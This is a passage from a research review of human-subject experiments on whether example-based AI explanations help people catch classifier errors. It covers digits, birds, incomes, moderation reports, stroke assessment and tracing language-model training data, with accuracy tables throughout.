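The twin program chooses the odd 9, because slant has almost no weight and the two loops are equally incomplete. A reviewer has little reason to object on seeing the 4 beside a 9 that looks just like it. The ordinary 9 would have exposed the mistake, because its loop is closed. The program also searches only among the 9s, so it can never return another 4. A large training set will usually contain a few badly written examples of the predicted class that resemble the misread digit, and a nearest-neighbour search is good at finding them.

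Ford and Keane's alternative builds a prototype for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across that class's training images. It then identifies the regions that matter most to the network's predictions for that class, and chooses the three training images that differ least from the prototype in those regions. The chosen examples were further from the digit under review than the nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The ranking formula uses the predicted class but not the digit under review, so the examples are more like pictures in a dictionary than precedents. The reviewer uses them to learn what the label means.

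*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an earlier paper from the same research group, found in two experiments with 349 people that the nearest examples from a twin system made people see wrong classifications as more correct. People also trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above about 4%. Kenny and colleagues likewise reported that explanations affected only how people perceived errors. The 2025 experiment had no group without examples, so typical examples may have avoided a harm that the nearest ones cause without being better than a prediction shown alone.

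It is also unclear how much the result depends on the unfamiliar script. Ford and Keane's earlier study, *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), compared Kannada digits with familiar ones, using three nearest examples each time and an error rate of 43%. Ford and Keane cite it as evidence that people struggle to use nearest examples when they don't know the script. They have not tested typical examples on digits that people can already read, or on images messier than clean, centred numerals.

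### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Photographs vary much more than digits. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs. Half worked with ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of mostly everyday things, and half with 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw the three nearest training images with that label, and others saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the photograph that most influenced the prediction.

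The table gives the results for unaltered photographs, half of which the network had mislabelled. The last column is the difference between the two acceptance rates. It would be zero for someone who could not tell right outputs from wrong ones, however trusting or suspicious they were.

| Photographs | Shown with the label and confidence | Accepted right outputs | Accepted wrong outputs | Difference |
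|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | nothing more | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | heatmap (GradCAM) | 89.1% | 40.6% | 48.5 |
| ImageNet | three nearest images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 |
| Dogs | nothing more | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Dogs | heatmap (GradCAM) | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 |
| Dogs | three nearest images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped people a little in judging both right and wrong outputs. When the network labelled one bee-eater as a lorikeet, people could see the mistake because the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. With dogs, the nearest images increased overreliance by almost nine percentage points. Two breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know dogs, so three pictures of the wrong breed seem to confirm the mistake.

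Before each question, every participant saw a short definition of the label and three random training images that the network had classified correctly with at least 90% confidence. These images were probably fairly typical of the class. The group with "nothing more" had therefore already seen examples, and the harm to the dog group came from adding the nearest ones. This strengthens the link with the Kannada result.

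The study's headline figure for dogs, however, favours showing nearest images. It estimates each group's accuracy on the natural mix of dog photographs, where the network is usually right. The group with nearest images scored highest, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence. About 71% of the natural mix consists of photographs that the network labels correctly and confidently. The group with nearest images accepted 97% of these and the group without nearest images only 87%, which outweighed the additional errors that the group with nearest images let through. Anyone who adopted the display for its overall accuracy would therefore get a reviewer who catches fewer mistakes.

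Some of the photographs had been altered in ways that people can barely see but that make a network misclassify them. For these, the nearest images again helped people reject wrong labels on ImageNet but made them accept more wrong labels on dogs. The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning specialists on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw heatmaps. That is too few people to settle much, and none of them worked without an explanation for comparison.

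### Marking the parts that match

A reviewer who sees three whole photographs has to guess which similarities matter. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a program designed to show them. The program finds the 50 training images nearest to the photograph. It then divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, finds the matching patches in each of these images, and ranks the images again by their five best matches. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the prediction. The reviewer sees up to five images with that label, with boxes around the matching patches. Because the program uses these examples to make the prediction, they are faithful in a way that a twin system's examples are not.

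The researchers tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 people for each display. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) later used the same photo collection to test another display, which shows the nearest image from each of the five most probable species, much as opposing counsel cites a counterexample. Sixty people took part, and the comparison group saw five images of the predicted species.

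| Study | Display | Accepted right outputs | Accepted wrong outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts | no examples | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31.1 |
| Matching parts | nearest images | 96.3% | 66.8% | 29.5 |
| Matching parts | images with matching parts marked | 86.0% | 46.6% | 39.4 |
| Rival species | five images of the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 |
| Rival species | one image from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 |

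(The 96.3% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy.) Plain nearest images made people accept more outputs, both right and wrong, as they had with dogs. Marking the matching parts and showing rival species both made people more suspicious. Suspicion alone cannot explain the results, because people also became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as the larger difference between the two acceptance rates shows.

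In the study of matching parts, each group judged the outputs of a different classifier, so some of the difference may come from which photographs and mistakes each group saw. A cleaner test comes from a further group, which saw the same kind of images as the group with marked parts, but without the boxes. Its overall accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 69.7% with the boxes, so the boxes seem to have helped. One photograph showed a *Sayornis*, a kind of small flycatcher, which the programs had labelled as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain nearest images accepted the label, and all three who saw marked parts rejected it. The researchers suggest that boxes on irrelevant background may have made people doubt the prediction. If so, the boxes exposed a bad basis for the prediction, as a court's stated reasons can expose a bad basis for its decision.

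On ImageNet, however, boxes marking parts of the images made no significant difference. People who saw no examples did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those who saw plain nearest images. This conflicts with the 2021 result, in which nearest images helped on ImageNet. The 2021 result is the better guide to the effect of the images themselves, because the same classifier made all the predictions in that study, while the later study compared different classifiers.

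### The price of showing rivals

*PCNN* gives the example of a photograph labelled as a Caspian tern. Five pictures of Caspian terns shown beside it all seem to match. When pictures of other tern species are added, a person can see that several species would fit about as well. They couldn't see this from examples of the predicted class alone, however the designer chose them.

But reviewers who saw the rival species also rejected a fifth of the correct labels. Half of the photographs in the experiment had wrong labels, whereas the classifier was right about 88.6% of the birds in the full test set. If people behaved the same way on 1,000 birds from that set, those who saw rivals would catch about 31 more errors than those who saw only the predicted species, but they would also reject about 99 more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would be 76%, compared with 83% for those who saw only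 the predicted species and 88.6% for someone who accepted every label.

The display would therefore be worthwhile if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right label, or if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. This assumes that people's acceptance rates don't change with the share of labels that are wrong, which is doubtful because reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Classifiers have also improved since these experiments, and a more accurate classifier makes the display less worthwhile because there are more right labels for reviewers to reject.

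Nguyen and colleagues also used the rival images to improve the classifier's accuracy. They trained a second program to judge whether two photographs show the same species, then had it compare the new bird with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable species. They used the results to adjust the classifier's confidence in each species, which raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% without any human effort. The program made these comparisons much better than people with no knowledge of birds, so it might be better to use the rivals this way first and show them to a person only when the result is still close.

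Naming the rival answers may not be enough without pictures to compare. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a related kind of help, top-2 assistance, on 122 items where the AI had low confidence, though it did not study picture examples. People became much more accurate on the 46 items the AI got right but showed no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. Seeing the AI's outputs led them to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. Splitting a task into smaller questions, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers, did not produce the same pattern.

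### "This looks like that"

A prototype network uses the comparison to make its prediction. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 in "This looks like that", learns ten prototypes for each bird species, each a small patch from a training photograph. To classify a new bird, the network finds the region most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarity scores by weights, adds them up for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. ProtoTree, a later design, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the prototype is present in the photograph.

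Since the prototypes produce the prediction, the explanation ought to be faithful. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it also helps people find errors. It ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering both prototype networks and two heatmap methods, and hid species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. With ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were nearly equal, at 66.0% and 62.8%. When participants had to pick the right prediction out of four, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

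People still wanted the explanations. Participants in all the studies said that an unexplained model would have to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, and 10.9 for high-risk ones, before they preferred it. This is a reason to be careful with studies that ask people which explanation they like.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores did not track people's ratings either. The network compares lists of activations and the reviewer compares pictures, so the network's score for two patches can differ from the reviewer's judgement of whether they match. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces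 a ProtoTree explanation with similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 for patches that may look quite different to a person, and describes the problem as unresolved.

The box around a matched region can mislead too. ProtoPNet calculates similarity on a coarse grid and then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), this assumes that each grid cell still corresponds to the same place in the photograph after the network has processed the image. If information from elsewhere has spread into the cell, the network may have based its match partly on the head or the background, even though the box surrounds only a wing.

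*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the HIVE study for grouping prototypes by species and hiding the similarity scores, since the networks use all the prototypes and scores. It also argues that people answer unreliably when asked to put fine-grained numbers on vague ideas. Both points cast more doubt on the correlation of 0.06 than on the results for wrong predictions, where people only had to say whether they believed the output. Showing a score of 0.99 beside a poor match might well have led people to accept more errors.

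Later studies have mostly examined the prototypes themselves. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist judged whether ProtoPNet's prototypes were characteristic of benign or malignant findings. She accepted about 88% of the malignant prototypes but only half of the benign ones. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), people who compared prototypes for heart traces preferred those from a slightly less accurate model. These judgments may affect whether doctors use a tool, but they don't show whether doctors would catch its mistakes.

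Inspecting prototypes can reveal a fault in the model before it causes any particular error. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes an experiment on a network deliberately chosen because it had come to rely on distracting patches planted in its training photographs of birds. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed a planted patch instead of a bird. Someone who looks through the whole set can find and remove these, but a reviewer who checks one prediction at a time, seeing only a handful of prototypes each time, could work for a long time without coming across any of them.

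The most encouraging recent result comes from a driving game. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict what an AI driver would do in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Prototypes helped them predict its failures without making them more confident overall. Predicting failures is different from rejecting a wrong label, but it is closer to catching errors than rating how good the prototypes look.

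### Examples that do not fit the prediction

In most of these experiments, all the examples on the screen belonged to the predicted class. A search through the whole training set can return examples from other classes, even when the prediction is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues call such examples an incorrect explanation in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three most similar training images showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

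They tested the effect of such examples on people who knew something about birds. Of the 136 participants, 67 saw picture examples and the rest saw written descriptions. A short identification test divided them into experts and non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds alone, then saw the AI's answer with its explanation and answered again. The AI was right about six of the 12. For half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, all three pictures showed the species the AI had named. For the others, at least two showed a different species. The screen did not name the species in the pictures.

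When the AI was wrong and an expert had started with the right answer, the expert kept it 57% of the time if the pictures showed other species, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had named. The consistent pictures were the "correct" explanation, yet they made experts more likely to abandon a right answer in the cases where a reviewer is most valuable.

In one example, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and the three nearest images were all Tennessee warblers. Morrison and colleagues class this explanation as "incorrect" because it does not support the AI's answer, but the label is misleading because the pictures show the true species. An expert could recognise the birds and take them as a warning that the AI may be wrong. Non-experts kept their own right answers about equally often whether the explanation was classed as correct or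 incorrect.

When the AI was right but the pictures did not match its answer, people who had started with a wrong answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. The switching rate fell by 26 percentage points for non-experts and by 16 for experts, though the drop for experts could be due to chance. Non-experts with picture examples got 49% of their final answers right when the pictures matched the AI's answer and 37% when they did not. They would have scored 50% by copying the AI every time. Experts working with the AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone. Written phrases such as "definitely" and "might be" beside the pictures made no detectable difference to either group.

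The figures for experts who kept their answers rest on few decisions, because each person saw only three birds of each kind and the figures leave out every bird the expert had misidentified at the start. The experiment also cannot show how reliably a mismatch signals an error in practice, because the researchers chose the cases so that mismatched pictures accompanied right and wrong answers equally often. The AI had correctly identified 86% of the 1,864 photographs from which they drew their examples. If mismatches occurred at the same rate among its right and wrong answers, about six in seven mismatches would be false alarms. A designer would need to measure the real proportion before telling reviewers to act on them.

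## Incomes, reviews and patients: similar examples in decisions about people

Most people have some idea what a truck driver earns or how a professor describes herself, whereas someone who has never studied warblers has little basis for questioning an AI's answer about one. People bring these ideas to any similar case they are shown. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they judged incomes and professions with an AI's help, the two tasks from the opening section. Their results show what led people to reject a wrong output and when the examples failed to help.

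### Two neighbours with known outcomes

Half the participants judged incomes and half judged professions. After deciding their 16 cases alone, they decided them again with the AI. For eight of the cases, the screen showed the two nearest training cases, each with its true outcome and the AI's prediction. For the other eight, it showed feature scores, which estimate how strongly each entry in a profile or word in a biography pushed the AI towards its answer. The AI was wrong on three of the eight cases in each set.

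With examples, people were right about 71% of the time on both tasks. That beat both the AI (62.5%) and the same people working alone (about 60%), a result called complementary performance. With feature scores, they were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on professions. The paper's combined counts for the two tasks show where the difference arose.

| AI's output | Shown with the prediction | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with the AI |
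|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | examples | 130 | 88 | 114 |
| Right | feature scores | 130 | 95 | 114 |
| Wrong | examples | 78 | 38 | 34 |
| Wrong | feature scores | 78 | 31 | 16 |

With either display, people made better decisions than they had alone when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people shown feature scores made about half as many correct decisions as they had alone. People shown examples gave up 14 right answers after seeing the AI's wrong one, but corrected 10 of their own mistakes. They therefore caught about as many errors as they would have alone, and the overall improvement came from the cases where the AI was right.

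That average hides a sharp split, which depends on how the AI had done on the two neighbours.

| AI's predictions for the two neighbours | Wrong outputs | Correct alone | Correct with examples | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 | 37 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 | 93 |

When the AI had misjudged both neighbours, people nearly always reached the right answer. One participant said the predictions were "completely off" from the actual incomes. Two misjudged neighbours never appeared beside a right output, so they caused no false alarms. For the other 55 wrong outputs, the number of correct decisions fell from 23 to 14. A single misjudged neighbour did little to protect people, perhaps because they could believe the other one.

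Where the examples worked best, people mainly used them as a record of the AI's performance. Similarly, a lawyer might show that higher courts have reversed the same judge in two similar cases, which is a reason to distrust the judge whatever those cases imply about the new one. A program could run this check and display a warning, so that nobody has to notice the mismatch. There is too little data to rule out a false-alarm rate of, say, 2%. Even at that rate, 1,000 decisions by an AI that is right 80% of the time would produce about 59 genuine warnings and 16 false ones, though the check would miss about 70% of the errors.

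People also overrode the AI because they already held a firm opinion. One participant ignored the prediction, reasoning that truck drivers who haul private goods have a tough job and earn well. Others compared details, much as a lawyer would. One of them correctly rejected the AI's label of "teacher" because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the biographies of both neighbours, who were professors. Firm opinions can be wrong, though. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they ended with the right answer in 26 of 42 cases with examples and 25 of 35 with feature scores.

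Feature scores seem to have interfered with people's own judgment. One participant complained that the highlighted words in a biography made them "think less". On the income task, participants who saw feature scores switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. Yet 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature scores, and 10 preferred examples. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores had done better with examples.

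The study has several weaknesses. No participants saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the improvement over working alone combines the effects of the prediction and the examples. Thinking aloud probably made people more attentive than they would normally be at work. Almost three-quarters of the participants used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts, so they were better able than most people to see what a mistake on a similar case implied.

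### When the true outcomes are missing

Many displays leave out the information that helped most in that study. In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, 288 people with little experience of lending decided whether to approve loans. One group saw the three nearest past applications with the AI's prediction for each. The display highlighted the entries that differed from the new application, which should have made comparison easier.

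The examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, on how often people followed the AI, or on how hard they found the task. Of the participants who saw examples, 11 described them as an easy or quick way to compare applications, and 11 said they lacked detail or were hard to trust. Participants followed the AI's prediction more often when its stated confidence was high, whichever display they had.

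Whether people saw the neighbours' true outcomes could explain the difference between the two studies. If the AI wrongly approves a loan and has also wrongly approved all three neighbours, a screen with only its predictions shows four approvals. If the screen also included the true outcomes, reviewers would see that the three neighbours should have been refused. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and procedure. Only the income and profession study asked people to decide alone first.

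An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin had a similar result, finding no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature scores did. Chen and colleagues note that it used only examples the AI had classified correctly, so participants could not see the AI fail on a similar case. This is like letting a lawyer cite only judgments that survived an appeal. Choosing examples this way makes each one more reliable, but it also gives reviewers less reason to doubt the AI.

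### How much an example could add

People are poor at spotting fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that showing people an AI's label improved their performance by more than 20% in relative terms. Adding explanations to the label led to about the same accuracy as simply telling people that the machine performed strongly. Explanations may therefore work by reassuring people, whatever they contain.

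Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the experiment using a measure of how much a piece of information could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each true answer, and who always chooses the action with the best expected score. The value of some information *V* is the reasoner's average score with it, minus the best average score without it:

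value of *V* = E[ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ] − max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the true state, *u* is the score for taking that action in that state, and E means the average. In an invented example, half of 100 reviews are fake and each correct verdict scores one point. A reader's verdicts are right 60% of the time, and the label of the nearest past review is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and each is as accurate on fake reviews as on genuine ones.

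| What the ideal reasoner knows | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Gain over knowing nothing about the review |
|---|---|---|
| Only that half the reviews are fake | 50 | – |
| The reader's verdict | 60 | 10 |
| The nearest review's label | 70 | 20 |
| Both | 70 | 20 |
| The full text of the review | 85 | 35 |

On its own, the neighbour's label adds 20 points. For someone who already has the reader's verdict, it adds only 10, from 60 to 70. Guo and colleagues call this second quantity the human-complementary value. It is more useful to a designer because a similar case can't improve reviewers' decisions if it contains only information they already have, however well it matches.

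The ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation if it already has the full text and the AI's prediction, because the program computes the explanation from those two things and the reasoner could work out anything the explanation implies. Real people can't do this, which is why examples might help them. A binding precedent would give even the ideal reasoner new information, since a judge could not have worked out from the facts of MacPherson's accident what New York's highest court had decided about the scaffold in *Devlin*.

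For the hotel reviews, two nearest examples or a heatmap of influential words each provided roughly 40–50% of the value of the full text. Each could supply between about a quarter and two-fifths of the value that readers' own verdicts missed. When the task was judging whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations tested could add almost nothing to readers' own verdicts, and in the experiment they changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. A designer could find out in advance how much an explanation could add by collecting some unaided decisions and calculating the complementary value.

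### Random heatmaps

The reanalysis also measured how much explanations helped people judge hotel reviews. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, nearest examples by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7.

Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake. The 95% confidence interval for its benefit is 3 to 10 points, and the interval for examples is 4 to 11, so most of the benefit of examples could have come from something other than their content. One likely reason is that people follow the AI more often when they see anything resembling an explanation, which raises accuracy whenever the AI is much better than they are.

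Suppose the AI labels 85% of reviews correctly, and people reject 30% of its labels without any idea which are wrong. They will be right 64% of the time. If a decorative display cuts their rejections to 20%, their accuracy rises to 71%. This 7-point gain, the same as for random heatmaps, occurs because people have become more overreliant on the AI. They now accept 80% of its wrong labels, up from 70%.

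A fair test of examples would therefore include a group who see arbitrary past cases, labelled in the same way as the nearest ones, and would count decisions on right and wrong outputs separately. The income and profession study counted them separately but had no such group. Still, reassurance alone does not easily explain its results for wrong outputs, where people improved when the AI had misjudged both neighbours and got worse when it hadn't.

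This may be part of the reason explanations have a mixed record. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Arguments on both sides

A court hears both sides before it decides, and an interface can similarly show users the arguments for each possible answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this idea on people reporting illegal posts. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and asks them to give reasons. Participants in the experiment had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post violated.

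The 450 participants, all living in Germany, were split into three equal groups. One group had no AI help, one saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone reviewed a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. The AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. For the post it got wrong, the single-suggestion display recommended the wrong provision, and the for-and-against display gave stronger support to that same provision.

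| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gain of 28 percentage points on wrong outputs is large. The loss of almost five points on right ones could be due to chance, though the study was not precise enough to rule out a real loss. If both figures are accurate, reviewers do better overall with the for-and-against display unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. This trade-off is much better than the one for birds, where people who saw rival species rejected a fifth of the correct labels.

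The for-and-against display helped most with near misses, where the wrong provision was close in meaning to the right one, such as public incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred. It helped less with irrelevant suggestions, such as a provision on private images, because people could often reject them without it. Near misses also lowered accuracy most, and irrelevant provisions least. Errors that were too broad, such as treating hate speech as defamation of a religion, fell in between.

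This matters for displays of similar cases because a search for the nearest case is likely to find plausible near misses, as it did with the dog breeds. Arguments may reveal near misses better than pictures do. A reviewer can learn from an argument against a provision which legal element is missing, as when a lawyer distinguishes a case, but has to find the difference between two pictures unaided.

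The protection applied only to choosing the provision. Neither form of AI help improved participants' written reasons. When the AI's error was too broad, 92% of the for-and-against group chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 82% of the group with one suggestion. This difference could be due to chance.

The accuracy tests also compared the two AI displays only with each other, so they do not establish that people who see both sets of arguments are more accurate than people reporting without AI. Only one of the displays recommended an answer, and some of the benefit may have come from removing that recommendation. A designer who adds opposing cases to a screen but leaves the AI's answer highlighted at the top may not get the same result.

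### AI models in place of participants

Testing every combination of cases, outcomes and arguments on people would take a lot of time and money. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried using AI models as stand-ins for human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human experiments, including the income and profession tasks. Each model judged cases with no help, with feature scores and with two nearest neighbours. The researchers then checked whether the three conditions ranked in the same order of accuracy as they had for people.

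On incomes, the average rank correlation between models and people was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine scored 0.5, meaning they swapped two adjacent conditions. The researchers left the profession task out of their main analysis because the models did so well unaided that help could make little difference.

The human order is a weak standard for a model to match. The only clear result was that people did best with examples. They scored 61.1% alone and 60.6% with feature scores, a difference so small that it might disappear if someone repeated the study. A model could therefore lose marks for failing to reproduce it.

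A more serious limit for this report's question is that the comparison used total accuracy. Models and people can rank two displays in the same order even if they accept different wrong outputs. Running one model many times also produces varied answers, but it doesn't reproduce the differences between a novice and an expert, or between a careful reviewer and a tired one. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to human studies. It could cheaply rule out unpromising displays before anyone is recruited, though a display that helps a model detect an error might not help a hurried loan officer.

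### Therapists and other experts

In medicine, the reviewer usually knows far more about the task than the participants did in most of these experiments. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) involved therapists who assess how well people move after a stroke. A patient lifts a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and the therapist judges the range of movement and whether the patient compensates, for example by leaning to one side. The AI made the same judgments from recorded joint positions.

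The therapists used the examples to get to know the AI before relying on it. For each patient, they could look through the nearest past cases and see the AI's output, the true score and how far therapists had agreed about each one. The level of agreement is useful because it shows a reviewer whether the neighbour's label was in dispute, much as a dissent does for a precedent.

Sixteen therapists tried the system with and without this introduction. Both versions showed feature scores beside the AI's judgment. With each version, the therapists assessed eight exercises alone and then again with the AI, which was wrong about four of them. The table gives their scores out of 100. Missed problems and false alarms both lower the score.

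| AI's output | Feature scores only: alone | Feature scores only: with AI | With examples as an introduction: alone | With examples as an introduction: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 84 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Wrong | 79 | 68 | 86 | 79 |
| All | 81 | 78 | 86 | 84 |

Wrong outputs lowered the therapists' scores by 11 points without the examples and by 7 with them. This is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' view that the examples helped therapists judge better when to rely on the AI. On the cases the AI got wrong, therapists working alone already scored 7 points higher in the version with examples. They also report that agreement with wrong outputs fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of all decisions. With 16 therapists assessing eight exercises each, that is a difference of about one exercise.

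In both versions, the therapists rejected about nine in ten of the AI's wrong outputs and accepted about nine in ten of its right ones. Even so, they did slightly worse overall with the AI than without it. The researchers had chosen cases so that half the outputs were wrong, and with a more typical share of errors the gains and losses would roughly cancel. The examples saved time, cutting the average assessment from 60 seconds to 45.

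Expertise affects both how people can use similar cases and how much they need them. Reviewers can judge whether a neighbour is comparable only if they know which differences matter, which is why bird experts, but not novices, could treat pictures of the wrong species as a warning. Noticing that the AI misjudged two similar cases takes much less knowledge, so Chen and colleagues expect examples with true outcomes to be especially helpful to people who know little about the task. Their five weakest participants scored 43.8% alone and 52.5% with examples. But people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have scored 62.5% by copying the AI.

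Experts, though, may already know what the example would tell them. Guo and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a decision about whether to order a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. On their own, the nearest past cases carried more usable information than feature scores. Neither added much information beyond the decisions the researchers had derived from the written radiology reports. No doctors took part, so the study estimates what examples could contribute but doesn't test how doctors would use them.

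In a study of child-welfare caseworkers that Chen and colleagues cite, less experienced workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further on their own. Tests on experienced staff may therefore be a poor guide to how newcomers will use the same screen. An agency that wants similar cases to protect against wrong scores would need to test them on the staff most likely to accept those scores.

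## Language models: source documents and written case records

The AI systems in the experiments on incomes, birds and patients learned from separate cases, so a search program could return one of those cases as an example. A language model learns from web pages, books and computer code, most of which record no decision. If such a model gives legal advice or decides whether a post breaks the rules, it is not obvious what counts as a similar case. Researchers have tried three kinds of training text: text with the same words as the output, text with a similar meaning, and text whose removal would have changed the output.

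### The same words

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in its training data. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation that publishes all their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the response, favouring long ones with uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then colours the documents by relevance, scored by the words they share with the whole conversation.

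In one example, an OLMo model linked the Space Needle in Seattle to the 1962 World's Fair. The user could open a page from the training data containing the same words and judge whether the source was reliable. But a false claim that many websites repeat will match training pages just as well as a true one. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

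Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token fragments but poorly on those longer than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces between the names appear in many documents.

### A similar meaning

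To search by meaning, a program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then uses nearest-neighbour search again to find the training texts whose lists are closest to the conversation's.

In the master's thesis *Find By Idea*, Martens (2025) tested this kind of display on 20 people. Martens fine-tuned a small language model on 32 questions and answers about the Academy Awards, NASA and the Nobel Prizes. Participants asked the model six questions with similar training examples on the screen and six without, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. For one question in each set, the training data contained two conflicting answers, and the model gave the wrong one.

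| Average trust in the answer | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict in the training data | 2.99 | 4.75 |
| Conflicting training data, model wrong | 3.18 | 3.06 |

The examples made people much more confident where the training data agreed, but barely changed their average trust in the wrong answers. Individual ratings of those answers varied widely. Some people noticed the conflict and dropped their rating to 1, while others looked only at the top example and missed the contrary answer in second place. Some also mistook the similarity percentage for the model's confidence in its answer.

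The test was unusually easy because the closest example usually contained the participant's exact question and an answer to it. Real training data will seldom include both, so the gain in confidence may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Documents that changed the output

A document can resemble a language model's output without having affected it. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with *k* = 1, only the most similar case can affect the prediction. In the reoffending example with age in years, only deleting the other 45-year-old changes the prediction, from low to high. Every document a language model trains on slightly adjusts the same set of numbers, called parameters, so a document that looks nothing like the output may still have influenced it.

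Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, define the influence of training document *j* on the response to query *i* as:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = ‖ *f*ᵢ(θ) − *f*ᵢ(θ₋ⱼ) ‖

Here θ stands for the model's parameters after normal training, and θ₋ⱼ for the parameters it would have after training without document *j*. The model's response to query *i* is *f*ᵢ, and the double bars denote the size of the difference. A document's influence is how much the response would change if the model had been trained without that document.

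Retraining a model once for every document would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result:

*I*(*i*, *j*) ≈ *g*ᵢᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ⱼ

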